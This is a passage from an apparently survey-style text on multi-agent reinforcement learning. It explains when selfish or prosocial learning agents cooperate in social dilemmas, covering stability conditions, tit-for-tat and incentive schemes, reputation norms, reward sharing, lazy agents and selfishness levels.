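This result assumes a partner with a fixed policy. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, work out when cooperation is stable among agents that are all learning. They require each action the policy prescribes to earn strictly more than the alternative, counting later rewards. In their basic game, a cooperator gives up c points so that its co-player gains b. With b = 3 and c = 1, and one point added to every payoff, this is the running Prisoner's Dilemma. For two Q-learners that see what both did in the previous round, grim trigger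 can be stable if γ > c/b, and this threshold is again 1/3.

A more forgiving policy, win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates after any round in which both players did the same thing and defects after any round in which they differed. Compared with cooperating, defecting against this policy gains 1 point immediately and loses 2 points in the next round, when both players defect, before cooperation resumes. Cooperating therefore gives the higher return only if 2γ > 1, or γ > 1/2. Because the punishment is shorter, agents must be more patient for it to deter them. Geng and colleagues found that grim trigger becomes unstable when γ is large and exploration is rare, whereas agents in their simulations reliably learned win-stay, lose-shift.

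Changes in the environment can also punish defection. In another of their games, any defection moves the players into a poorer state, where cooperation produces a smaller benefit. They stay there until both cooperate. Agents that observe only the state can then learn to cooperate in both states to protect their own future returns, provided that γ > c/(b_A − b_B), where b_A and b_B are the benefits in the rich and poor states.

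This cooperation is possible only in groups below a certain size. Geng and colleagues also study a group of k players whose contributions are multiplied by r_A in the rich state or r_B in the poor one, then divided equally. Each defector makes a move to the poor state more likely, and the group can return to the rich state only if everyone cooperates. Full cooperation is stable only if k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B). With multipliers of 3 and 1.5, the limit is 4.35 at γ = 0.9, so four players can sustain cooperation. Since γ is always below 1, the limit stays below 4.5, and five players cannot sustain cooperation however patient they are.

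### Why independent learners often miss it

These conditions determine only whether cooperation can last once it is in place. Two agents that are just starting to learn do not yet punish defection, and against a partner choosing at random, defecting earns 1 point more per round than cooperating. Mutual defection is also stable at any γ. If the co-player always defects, an agent that switches to cooperation loses 1 point per round and gains nothing in return, so both agents must switch at about the same time to escape.

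Lack of memory is another obstacle to cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, note that an agent that sees only the current screen of the Coin Game cannot reciprocate cooperation, because the screen doesn't show who took which coin earlier. Memory makes reciprocity possible, but mutual defection remains a possible outcome. Even in the simplest repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a one-round memory, they found that learning can lead to defection more readily than to cooperation.

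*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) examines that simplest case. An agent that remembers one round has 16 possible deterministic policies, and at most three of them form an equilibrium when both agents use the same one: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. The agents in the paper never stop exploring, so they keep moving between policies, and the useful measure is the share of time they spend cooperating.

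According to Meylahn and Schäfer, this depends mainly on the gap between an agent's estimates for its best action and for the alternative. If the gap is small, a few unlucky rounds can reverse the order of the estimates and change the agent's policy. In a simplified calculation that uses the running payoffs and leaves out exploration, defecting is worth 1 point more than cooperating when both agents always defect, whatever γ is. When both use win-stay, lose-shift, cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation is worth 2γ − 1 more than defecting. That is 0.8 at γ = 0.9 and always less than 1, so defection is harder to disrupt. If mutual cooperation paid 3.5 instead of 3, the gap at γ = 0.9 would be 1.75, and cooperation would be more stable. In simulations, the boundary that Meylahn and Schäfer derived from such gaps predicted well which settings led to mostly cooperative play, with F1 scores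 (a measure of classification accuracy, where 1 is perfect) between 0.85 and 0.95.

The practical concern is with shops and airlines whose pricing software learns to keep prices high. The sellers' programs are cooperating in the technical sense, but customers, who are not players in the game, pay the higher prices. Egoistic agents can therefore achieve a high collective return while harming people outside the group.

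Small details of how selfish agents learn can also affect whether they cooperate. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) models a population of selfish learners who adjust their policies in whichever direction raises their payoff. In this model, differences in how fast individuals learn can determine whether the population ends up defecting unconditionally or cooperating at close to the level that is best for everyone. Geng and colleagues found that agents that update from smaller samples escape defection sooner, because their estimates fluctuate more.

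Egoistic agents may also cooperate by mistake. Geng and colleagues describe Q-learners in a one-shot dilemma that start with optimistic estimates, explore too little and keep cooperating more often than they defect. With b = 3 and c = 1, this can happen when less than about 42% of their actions are exploratory. Defection would earn them more, and they stop favouring cooperation when they explore enough to discover this. An experimenter who sees egoists cooperate should check whether a trained defector would do better against the same partners.

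### Partners that respond

Agents can do better if their co-players make cooperation worthwhile. Lerer and Peysakhovich built such a co-player by adapting tit-for-tat, the policy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. A grid game has no single move to copy, so they first trained two policies. Two agents each trained on their own points learned to defect by grabbing every coin, while two trained on the sum of their points learned to cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

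During play, the agent begins with the cooperative policy and keeps a running account of its partner's cheating:

1. When the partner does something the cooperative policy would not have done, the agent simulates how the game would continue after each of the two actions.
2. The difference in the partner's expected points goes into the account.
3. If the account passes a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for just long enough to cost the partner more than it gained.
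4. The agent then clears the account and goes back to cooperating.

The table gives average results from the Coin Game tournament. "Safety" is the agent's score against a defector minus what a defector would have earned in its place. "Incentive" is how much more the partner earns by always cooperating than by always defecting.

| Policy | Score against a copy of itself | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
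| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Adapted tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Grim trigger did no better than plain defection because it treated any departure from its own version of cooperation as defection. The adapted tit-for-tat agent measured how much the partner gained from a move, so it tolerated harmless differences in playing style.

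Lerer and Peysakhovich then paired each fixed policy with a newly initialised agent that learned only from its own points. The learner took all the coins when its partner always cooperated, but it learned to cooperate with the adapted tit-for-tat agent, and both earned more. A purely egoistic reward can therefore be enough to produce cooperation if the partner responds in the right way. Independent learning doesn't provide everything the tit-for-tat agent needed, which included a cooperative policy trained on both agents' points, a way to estimate what its partner gains, and a hand-written rule for switching. Even a designer who cared only about their own agent's score would have reason to build a tit-for-tat agent.

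Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, try to do without the hand-written rule. They train self-interested sequence models, which are networks that take in the history of the episode so far, against diverse co-players. The agents learn to work out which co-player they are facing and adapt to it within the episode. Adapting makes them vulnerable to extortion, because a co-player can steer their responses to its own advantage. When both sides can be steered this way, the mutual pressure leads them to cooperate. Each agent still learns from its own reward by a standard method, but it needs a memory of the episode and varied co-players in training.

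### Paying a co-player to cooperate

An egoist may also gain by rewarding cooperation. Suppose one agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the running example offers its co-player 1.1 points for cooperating, then defects. The co-player earns 0 + 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. The first agent keeps 4 − 1.1 = 2.9. Both are better off than under mutual defection, though the first agent gets nearly all the benefit. If both agents make this offer, both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each earns 3.

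Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble discovering this, because a reward from another agent changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, usually several episodes later. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives each agent an ordinary policy and a separately trained incentive function, which decides how much to reward the others for what they do. After an episode, the recipients update their policies on their own points plus the rewards they received. The agents then play another episode, and each giver adjusts its incentive function according to how the recipients' new behaviour affected the giver's own points, minus a penalty for the rewards it gave.

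In a game called Escape Room, an agent earns 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only while another agent holds a lever and loses 1 point for doing so. Two ordinary egoistic learners never solved the game and ended with a negative total. Two agents with incentive functions came close to the maximum total of 9, as one learned to pull the lever and the other learned to reward it. In a small two-player version of Cleanup, one agent specialised in cleaning the river while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total approached that of a single controller trained to maximise both agents' points.

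To adjust its payments, an agent needs information about how they will change its co-players' policies. In the basic version, it has direct access to those policies and their updates. In a decentralised version, it estimates them from the co-players' observations, actions and rewards, which requires knowledge that the co-players learn by reinforcement. Recipients cannot refuse a payment. The method can produce exploitation as well as cooperation. When Yang and colleagues paired one of these agents with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ordinary learner cooperated and the paying agent defected, as in the one-sided example above.

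Whether the payments work also depends on the size of the rewards. If all payoffs in the running example were ten times larger, defecting would earn 10 points more than cooperating. A payment capped at 3 points, the limit Yang and colleagues set for their Prisoner's Dilemma, would no longer make up the difference. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found that agents of this kind cooperated under the original payoffs but did worse after a simple rescaling, even though greed and fear stayed in the same proportions.

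Their alternative, DRIVE, bases payments on differences between rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one, and both adjust their training rewards by that difference. If one agent keeps defecting while the other keeps cooperating, the defector reports 4, the cooperator replies 0 − 4 = −4, and their training rewards become 0 for the defector and 4 for the cooperator. Mutual cooperation still gives 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, so cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does. This holds at any scale of payoffs. In versions of the Coin Game and Harvest, DRIVE agents kept cooperating while the experimenters steadily raised, shrank or otherwise altered the rewards during training.

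In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, however, DRIVE gives each agent the co-player's payoff in place of its own, which is exactly an altruist's reward. DRIVE is therefore weak evidence that an egoistic reward is enough, because its protocol replaces that reward. It also needs agents to follow the protocol honestly. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could undermine cooperation, and if no agent takes part, the result is ordinary independent learning.

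### Reputation

Rewarding or punishing a partner is of little use in a large population where the same two agents rarely meet twice. Reputation lets strangers punish an agent for how it treated others. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) reports preliminary results for 500 Q-learners that meet in random pairs to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent sees both players' reputations, good or bad, before choosing. A central system then updates the reputations according to a social norm.

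The choice of norm determined the outcome:

| Norm | Actions that earn a good reputation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | cooperating with the good, defecting against the bad | cooperation |
| Simple Standing | the same, and also cooperating with the bad | cooperation |
| Image Score | cooperating with anyone | defection |
| Shunning | cooperating with the good only | defection |

Under the two successful norms, an agent can refuse to help a bad partner without damaging its own reputation. Under Image Score, refusing gives the agent the same bad reputation as the partner, so an egoist has less reason to punish. Geng and colleagues found stable cooperation under this norm, but in their simulation the agents always defected against bad partners and only had to learn how to treat good ones. In that setup, cooperation requires γ·q > c/b, where q is the chance of seeing a partner's reputation.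 With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, agents have to see it more than about 37% of the time.

Cooperation in Chiva Gil's population also had a tipping point. Once enough agents treated good and bad partners differently, the rest quickly did the same. Reaching that point took fewer such agents under Stern Judging than under Simple Standing. Rewards stayed egoistic, but to cooperate the agents needed public information about strangers and a suitable norm for producing it. Here, a central authority supplied both without error.

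### Learning only from matching actions

*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) starts from the economist John Roemer's idea that each person should take the action they would want everyone to take. A Kant-Q agent receives its own environmental reward and applies the ordinary Q-learning update, but only on steps where all agents happened to choose the same action. Unlike an ordinary Q-learner, it therefore estimates what it will earn if every agent does what it does. The method changes neither the reward nor what agents know about each other's past.

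In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this removes the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. If all agents cooperate from now on, each earns 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. If all defect once and then cooperate, each earns 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28. After 300,000 steps, the Kant-Q agents always cooperated, while independent Q-learners always defected.

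In a simulated fishery, the stock doubles each month up to a limit and each agent chooses how much to catch. Five independent Q-learners emptied the lake in the first month and caught 20 tons each on average. Five Kant-Q agents kept the fishery going for the full 12 months and caught 120 tons each, and 200 Kant-Q agents did equally well.

However, the fishery agents learned the sustainable policy only when they agreed on a random seed beforehand, so that all of them explored the same action at the same time. When they explored separately, they failed to learn it, and the lake collapsed after 5.4 months on average. With eight possible catches, five agents exploring separately rarely choose the same one. At the experiment's exploration rate, all five try a given action together about once in a million visits to a state if none of them currently prefers it.

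Kant-Q also needs a symmetric game, in which swapping the players changes nothing, and a signal that shows each agent whether everyone's actions matched. These conditions suit copies of one program better than agents from different developers. A Kant-Q agent is egoistic by the definition used here, since it learns only from its own points. But it maximises its return only among policies that everybody could follow together, and it discards the evidence that exploiting others would earn it more points.

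It also discards evidence of being exploited. Suppose an agent has learned to cooperate with copies of itself, with estimates of 30 for cooperating and 28 for defecting, and then meets a partner that always defects. Whenever the agent cooperates, the two actions differ and it learns nothing. When it defects while exploring, the actions match, but the correction is calculated as if everyone will cooperate again afterwards, so the estimate for defecting stays at 28. The agent keeps preferring cooperation and earns 0 points each time it cooperates, while its partner earns 5.

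## Adding a share of others' reward to the agent's own

The most direct way to make an agent prosocial is to mix its co-player's points into its training reward:

training reward = (1 − a) × own environmental reward + a × co-player's environmental reward

The weight on others, a, runs from 0 to 1. At a = 0 the agent is an egoist. At a = 0.5 a point counts the same whoever receives it, so the agent learns to maximise the pair's total. At a = 1 only the co-player's points count, so the agent is a pure altruist. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, experimented mostly with weights of 0 and 0.5. They warn that an agent with a weight close to 1 may learn a policy that is bad for itself and wasteful for the pair.

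Suppose an action costs the agent x points and gives its co-player y. It raises the agent's training reward if a·y > (1 − a)·x, so for every point the agent gives up, the co-player has to gain more than (1 − a)/a:

| Weight on others (a) | Gain to the co-player needed per point given up |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | more than 3 |
| 0.5 | more than 1 |
| 0.8 | more than 0.25 |
| 1 | anything above 0 |

At a = 0.5, the agent makes a sacrifice only if it raises the two agents' total points. At a = 0.8, it will give up 4 points so that its co-player gets 2. If both agents do this every round, each loses 2 points per round. Neither has a reason to stop, because giving adds 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to an agent's training reward whatever the other does. But both would have a higher training reward if neither gave, so they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where giving takes the place of defecting.

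An agent with a weight below 0.5 sometimes fails to help others when doing so would raise the total reward. In some dilemmas, though, a weight well below 0.5 is enough for cooperation.

### More than two agents

In a larger group, the designer has to decide how to combine the co-players' rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer mixed in the average of everyone's reward, the agent's own included. Guo and colleagues, in their SocialJax experiments, used the average over the co-players only. A third option is to add the co-players' rewards up. At a = 0.5, the three rules value an agent's own point against one co-player's point as follows:

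| What the agent mixes in | Group of 5 | Group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the co-players' rewards | 4 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Mean of everyone's rewards | 6 to 1 | 101 to 1 |
| Sum of the co-players' rewards | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

If a weights the mean of the co-players' rewards, a = 0.5 treats everyone equally only in a pair. In a group of five, an agent with a = 0.5 gives up 1 point only if the other four together gain more than 4. To weigh all N members equally, an agent needs a = 1 − 1/N, which is 0.8 for a group of five.

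The sum keeps the weights equal, but the agent's own reward makes up a fifth of the total weight in a group of five and a hundredth in a group of 100. Peysakhovich and Lerer chose the average because, with many others, an agent trained on the sum would effectively ignore its own reward. Guo and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by reporting the value of a co-player's point divided by the value of the agent's own. This ratio ranges from 0 when the agent is an egoist to 1 when everyone shares the reward equally, whatever the size of the group.

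### The Stag Hunt theorem

Peysakhovich and Lerer, who also built the adapted tit-for-tat agent for the Coin Game, considered a designer who controls only one of several agents that learn alongside each other. They asked whether that agent could earn more points if it trained on something other than its own points.

In a Stag Hunt it can. They define a generalised Stag Hunt by R > T ≥ P > S: hunting together pays best, foraging is safe, and hunting alone pays worst. Let p be the probability an agent assigns to its partner hunting. The agent does at least as well by hunting as by foraging when

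p·R + (1 − p)·[(1 − a)·S + a·T] ≥ p·[(1 − a)·T + a·S] + (1 − p)·P

The brackets hold the two outcomes in which the players' points differ, so only there does the weight on others change anything. Solving for p gives the threshold above which the agent hunts:

p* = [(P − S) − a·(T − S)] / (R + P − S − T)

Consider a two-player game where hunting together gives each player a reward of 2, hunting alone gives −2, and foraging gives 1 whatever the partner does. If the partner hunts with probability p, an egoist expects 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2 from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it hunts only if p is at least 0.75.

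For an agent with a = 0.5, hunting alone is worth −0.5 instead of −2, because the partner's point from foraging now counts. Foraging while the partner hunts is also worth −0.5, instead of 1, because the partner's loss counts. Hunting is then worth 2.5p − 0.5 and foraging 1 − 1.5p, so hunting is the better choice when p is above 0.375, half the egoist's threshold.

The theorem states that the basin of attraction of mutual hunting, the set of starting beliefs from which the agents learn to hunt together, grows as either agent puts more weight on the other's reward. Each agent plays its best response to its current belief about its partner, then moves that belief towards what the partner did. If both start above their thresholds, they hunt, become more confident and keep hunting. If both start below, they settle on foraging. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on the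 details of the learning rule.

For a sense of scale, suppose each agent's initial belief is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1:

| Pair | Start on course for hunting | Start on course for foraging | Could go either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two egoists | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| An egoist and an agent with a = 0.5 | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Two agents with a = 0.5 | 39% | 14% | 47% |

One prosocial agent halves the share of starts that lead straight to foraging, mostly by moving them into the undecided column.

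The theorem also states that mutual hunting is the only outcome learning can settle on if either agent's weight is high enough. The required weight is (P − S)/(T − S), where the threshold p* reaches zero. In the example it is 1, so only a selfless agent would meet it. In the Stag Hunt that Leibo and colleagues used, with payoffs of 4, 1, 0 and 3 for R, P, S and T, it is 1/3. An agent with a = 0.5 hunts there even if it is certain that its partner won't. The result extends to symmetric games with more strategies if every pair of strategies forms a Stag Hunt.

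### How caring about a partner can pay

In the game with payoffs 4, 1, 0 and 3, an egoistic agent whose prosocial partner hunts consistently earns 4 by hunting and 3 by foraging, so it can learn to hunt from its own reward alone. Once it does, both agents earn 4 points per round instead of 1. The prosocial agent therefore raises its own environmental return by training on a reward that includes a share of its partner's.

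While its partner is still learning to hunt, the prosocial agent earns 0 per round, when it could have earned 1 by foraging. If the partner takes 30 rounds to learn, the agent falls 30 points behind and needs 10 rounds of joint hunting to catch up. In the game where a lone hunter loses 2, the same delay leaves the agent 90 points behind, and it needs 90 rounds to catch up. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the agent does better to be selfish if its partner never adapts.

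### Where one prosocial agent was enough

The theorem covers two players who choose between labelled actions. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested how far the idea carries beyond that.

The first experiment used the matrix game, with a payoff of 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging and a varying penalty for hunting alone. The agents learned by directly adjusting the probabilities of their actions. Egoistic agents did worse as the penalty grew. Making one of the two agents prosocial helped almost as much as making both so, though neither change guaranteed that the pair would hunt together.

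Next they placed five agents on a network, where each agent chose one action and played it against all its neighbours. In a star, four outer agents are linked only to a central one. Making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt, because each outer agent does better by hunting whenever the centre hunts. In a fully connected group, one prosocial agent had little influence. With a penalty of −2, an egoist there needs three of its four neighbours to hunt just to match the reward of 1 from foraging. If only one does, hunting earns it −1 on average.

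The hardest case was the weakest-link game. Each of five players chooses an effort from 0 to 5, loses that many points, and receives A times the lowest effort in the group. With A = 3, five players who all choose 5 earn 10 each, and five who all choose 0 earn nothing. Even when A was high and all five agents were prosocial, the group coordinated poorly on the best outcome. This may be because an agent that raises its effort from 0 to 1 while another is still at 0 loses a point and helps nobody, so concern for others gives it no reason to raise its effort alone.

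The remaining games require agents to learn whole policies. Three take place on a 5 × 5 grid:

- **Markov Stag Hunt.** A plant is worth 1 point. The stag gives both agents 5 if they step on it together and costs an agent points if it steps there alone. The stag moves towards whichever agent is closer.
- **Harvest** (unrelated to Commons Harvest). Picking a young plant gives the picker 1 point. Waiting until it matures gives both agents 2, whoever picks it.
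- **Escalation.** Each time the agents step onto a lit square together, both earn 1 point and the next square lights up. If one breaks the streak, the *other* loses points in proportion to its length.

The fourth, Escalation Pong, applies the rules of Escalation to the Atari game Pong. Every hit earns both players 1 point, and when one misses, the other receives a penalty that grows with the length of the rally. The agents learned to play from the screen image alone over 380,000 games.

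Prosocial rewards helped in all four games, but not equally. In both Escalation games, payoffs changed smoothly with the size of the risk and with prosociality, because a pair can settle on a streak of any length. In Harvest, a single prosocial agent was useful, because agents acting at random sometimes pick a mature plant, and once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too.

In the Markov Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent made little difference. The stag chases the nearest agent, which usually meets it alone during early, random play, so even a prosocial agent learns that meeting the stag is harmful. Pairs of prosocial agents had more success because each also had a reason to keep its partner from being gored. In another version, the stag ran away from the agents, and they never learned to hunt it even at moderate penalties. They hardly ever reached it together by accident, so they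 had little chance to learn from the larger reward that prosociality can give for cooperating.

### Exploitation

In a Prisoner's Dilemma the partner's incentives are different. With the running payoffs of 3, 1, 0 and 4, an agent with a = 0.5 has these training rewards:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2 | 1 |

The agent cooperates whatever its co-player does, so an egoist can exploit it just as it can a pure altruist. When exploited, the prosocial agent gets a training reward of 2, and defecting in return would lower that to 1, so more training would not teach it to defect. One-sided exploitation is now an equilibrium of the training rewards, though not of the environmental rewards.

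An agent that puts weight on its partner's reward and so hunts steadily in a stag hunt teaches an egoistic partner to hunt too. In a social dilemma, the same weight leads the agent to cooperate steadily, which teaches an egoistic partner to defect. A designer who doesn't know which kind of game the agent will face can't predict which effect the weight will have. For social dilemmas, Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend policies that cooperate only if the partner does.

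Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) ran a less artificial test in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, training agents to negotiate a contract with six possible clauses. Each clause is worth a positive or negative number of points to each agent, and the two agents value clauses differently. They take turns proposing which clauses to include until one accepts the other's offer by repeating it, or until they have made 30 offers without a deal. An agent's score is its points as a share of the most it could have earned.

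A selfish agent's reward was its own score. A prosocial agent received its own score only if the deal was optimal, meaning that both sides came out ahead and neither could have scored more without the other scoring less. Any other deal gave it −0.5, and both kinds of agent got −0.5 if the talks failed. The other side's score affects the prosocial agent's reward only by determining whether a deal is optimal, and is not added as a weighted term. The agent's concern for others is therefore mild and closer to a dislike of waste, since between two optimal deals it still prefers the one that gives it the higher score, as a selfish agent would.

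The experimenters trained selfish and prosocial agents against each kind of opponent, then matched agents that had not trained together. Averaging their figures for these pairs gives the following scores for the agent named in each row:

| | Against a prosocial agent | Against a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosocial agent** | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| **Selfish agent** | 0.72 | 0.45 |

In every mixed pair, the selfish agent outscored the prosocial one. Being selfish raised an agent's score against a prosocial opponent (0.72 versus 0.60) but not against a selfish one, because two selfish strangers reached a deal only 59% of the time, compared with 98% for two prosocial ones. The table therefore shows greed but essentially no fear, so the game resembles Chicken more than the Prisoner's Dilemma. The averages come from only four trained agents, so the small differences mean little.

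Sunder and colleagues also had 38 colleagues negotiate with the agents and rewarded them for every game in which they outscored one:

| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Talks ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, trained against selfish | 0.58 | 0.44 | 74% |
| Selfish, trained against prosocial | 0.61 | 0.39 | 72% |
| Prosocial, trained against selfish | 0.57 | 0.57 | 93% |
| Prosocial, trained against prosocial | 0.58 | 0.62 | 87% |

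The selfish agents look much stronger when measured by games won. But the prosocial agents scored almost as many points as the selfish ones, and their opponents scored over 40% more on average than the selfish agents' opponents did. Whether prosocial training hurt performance here depends on whether the designer wants the agent to earn points or to beat its opponents.

One other agent in the experiment did train on a true weighted sum. Its reward was the total of both sides' scores, equivalent to a = 0.5, and at each turn it chose which of the four trained behaviours to use. It learned to open with selfish offers and concede later, so valuing both sides equally did not make it easy to exploit. Against the two selfish agents it scored 0.54 and 0.55, more than the prosocial agents scored against unfamiliar selfish opponents, although it had the advantage of training against all four.

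### Noisier rewards

A prosocial agent has a harder learning problem even when nobody exploits it, because its training reward also depends on things it didn't do. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that an agent often has little influence on what others earn, in which case the added reward is mostly noise that slows learning.

Suppose five agents pick apples independently, with equally variable harvests, and one of them tries a new route that brings in one extra apple per episode. If it learns from its own harvest, it has to detect that gain against the variation in one harvest. If it learns from the group's total, the gain is still one apple but the variance is five times as large, so the agent needs about five times as many episodes to be equally sure that the route is better. In a group of 100, it would need about a hundred times as many. Using the group's average instead of its total doesn't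 help, because averaging shrinks the gain along with the noise.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting trade-off. Individual rewards are easier to learn from but lead to social dilemmas. A shared reward removes the conflict of interest, but the agents cannot tell from a single number which of them earned it.

### Lazy agents

The best-known consequence of a fully shared reward is the lazy agent problem, named by Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. In their simplest example, one agent learned a useful policy and the other did almost nothing. The second agent's exploration interfered with the first agent's behavior and lowered the team's reward, so learning discouraged the second agent from acting.

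They illustrate this with a two-player football team that learns from the number of goals it scores. The better player scores from 30% of its shots and the weaker one from 10%. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing, the team loses 0.2 goals on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting. It then misses the practice that might have raised its scoring rate to 30%.

Calling an agent "lazy" is misleading when all agents receive exactly the same reward, because the word suggests free-riding. An agent that fails to contribute lowers its own training reward as much as anyone's. It stays idle because each small step towards contributing lowers the shared reward at first, and because it keeps receiving reward whatever it does. When the reward is only partly shared, the agent can also free-ride, because it still gains something extra from its own points.

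Sunehag and colleagues kept the shared reward but changed how the agents learn from it. Their network estimates the team's future reward as a sum of parts, one per agent, each calculated from that agent's observations. The team's reward trains the sum, and each agent acts on its own part. In their two-player tasks, this method did much better than independent learning or a single controller. In the SocialJax games, Guo and colleagues found that the method beat egoistic training in several cases but did poorly in the harder dilemmas.

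Another remedy is to share less. Guo and colleagues trained agents at five levels of sharing, from purely individual to fully common reward. These are the collective returns in four of their nine games:

| Game | 0 (egoistic) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (common) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
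| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

The column headings give the value of a co-player's point relative to the agent's own. In Gift Refinement, where a token becomes more valuable when an agent gives it away, groups earned much less with anything short of full sharing. In Clean Up, groups with a common reward earned little more than half as much as those at the middle setting. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward makes it easier for agents to learn what their own actions achieved, but they did not test this explanation separately. The groups at the best setting cleaned about as many river tiles as those with a common reward, so the common-reward groups probably did not earn less because agents neglected cleaning.

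Sharing rewards can also leave the work to one agent. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs in Cleanup either on their own points or on the average of both agents' points. In all ten runs of each kind, one agent cleaned the river and the other picked the apples. In a version where the cleaning beam failed half the time, training on the average raised the pair's total by half, but equality fell from 0.34 to 0.06, where 0 means that one agent takes everything. The average is the same whichever agent eats the apples, so it gives neither agent an incentive to divide them evenly.

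The division of labour was also inefficient. Pairs whose reward also favoured equal outcomes usually shared the cleaning and earned about 70% more than pairs trained on the average reward. Wei and colleagues found that raising the weight on the other agent's reward in those pairs at first led both agents to clean more, but at extremely high weights the work and the rewards became very unequal again.

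The problem has since reappeared in teams of language models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists it as a recurring failure in training these teams, where one model contributes almost nothing and receives equal credit. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined a pair of agents in which one plans the solution to a maths problem and the other carries it out. Both learn from a single reward for the final answer. The researchers measured an agent's contribution by hiding each of its messages from the model and checking how much the next message changed.

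Before training, both agents contributed substantially. After training, the agent assigned to carry out the plan often returned a blank or copied what the planner had written, and the pair's score on a standard set of maths problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4. This laziness arose even though the two agents were the same network with different instructions. Sunehag and colleagues had suggested sharing a network as a protection against laziness.

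The shared reward only partly caused the laziness. Zhang and colleagues traced some of it to the training formula, which divides each update by the number of turns in the conversation. When two conversations reach the same correct answer, the formula therefore tends to reinforce the shorter more strongly, and conversations with a lazy agent are shorter. Removing the division reduced but did not eliminate the problem, so they also gave each step credit for how much it influenced the next.

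## How much weight on others a dilemma requires

A reward that includes other agents' points is noisier to learn from, and it can leave an agent idle or open to exploitation. A designer therefore has reason to put no more weight on others' points than the dilemma requires. Two measures from game theory give that minimum, and both also indicate how strongly an agent's own interest conflicts with the group's in a given game.

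### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a multiple of the group's total to each player's payoff:

new payoff = own payoff + α × sum of all players' payoffs

The selfishness level of a game is the smallest α at which some Nash equilibrium of the new game gives the group its highest possible total payoff. This α is unrelated to the learning rate α in Q-learning.

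In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the highest total, 6, and each player's new payoff is 3 + 6α. A player who switches to defection gets 4 + 4α, because its own payoff rises to 4 and the total falls to 4. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when 3 + 6α ≥ 4 + 4α, which simplifies to α ≥ 1/2, so the selfishness level is 1/2.

A quicker way to get the same number is to divide what a player gains by deviating from the best outcome by what the group as a whole loses. Here the player gains 1 and the group loses 2, so the ratio is 1/2. If a player has several tempting deviations, the largest ratio sets the level. Multiplying every payoff by ten, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change the level.

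In the new payoff, each of the agent's own points counts for 1 + α and each of the co-player's counts for α. The weight on the co-player, as a share of the total, is therefore α/(1 + 2α), which is 1/4 when α = 1/2.

### The self-interest level

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) start from a transfer of points between agents. Under reward exchange, each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among its co-players:

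reward after exchange = s × own reward + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × sum of the co-players' rewards

This is the weighted-sum reward with a = 1 − s and the co-players' rewards averaged. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while each still prefers to cooperate whatever the others do.

In the running example, an agent whose co-player cooperates gets 3 by cooperating and 4s by defecting. If the co-player defects, the agent gets 4(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting. In both cases, the agent is indifferent at s = 3/4 and prefers to cooperate at any lower value. The self-interest level is therefore 3/4, which leaves a weight of 1/4 on the co-player, the same as the selfishness level gives.

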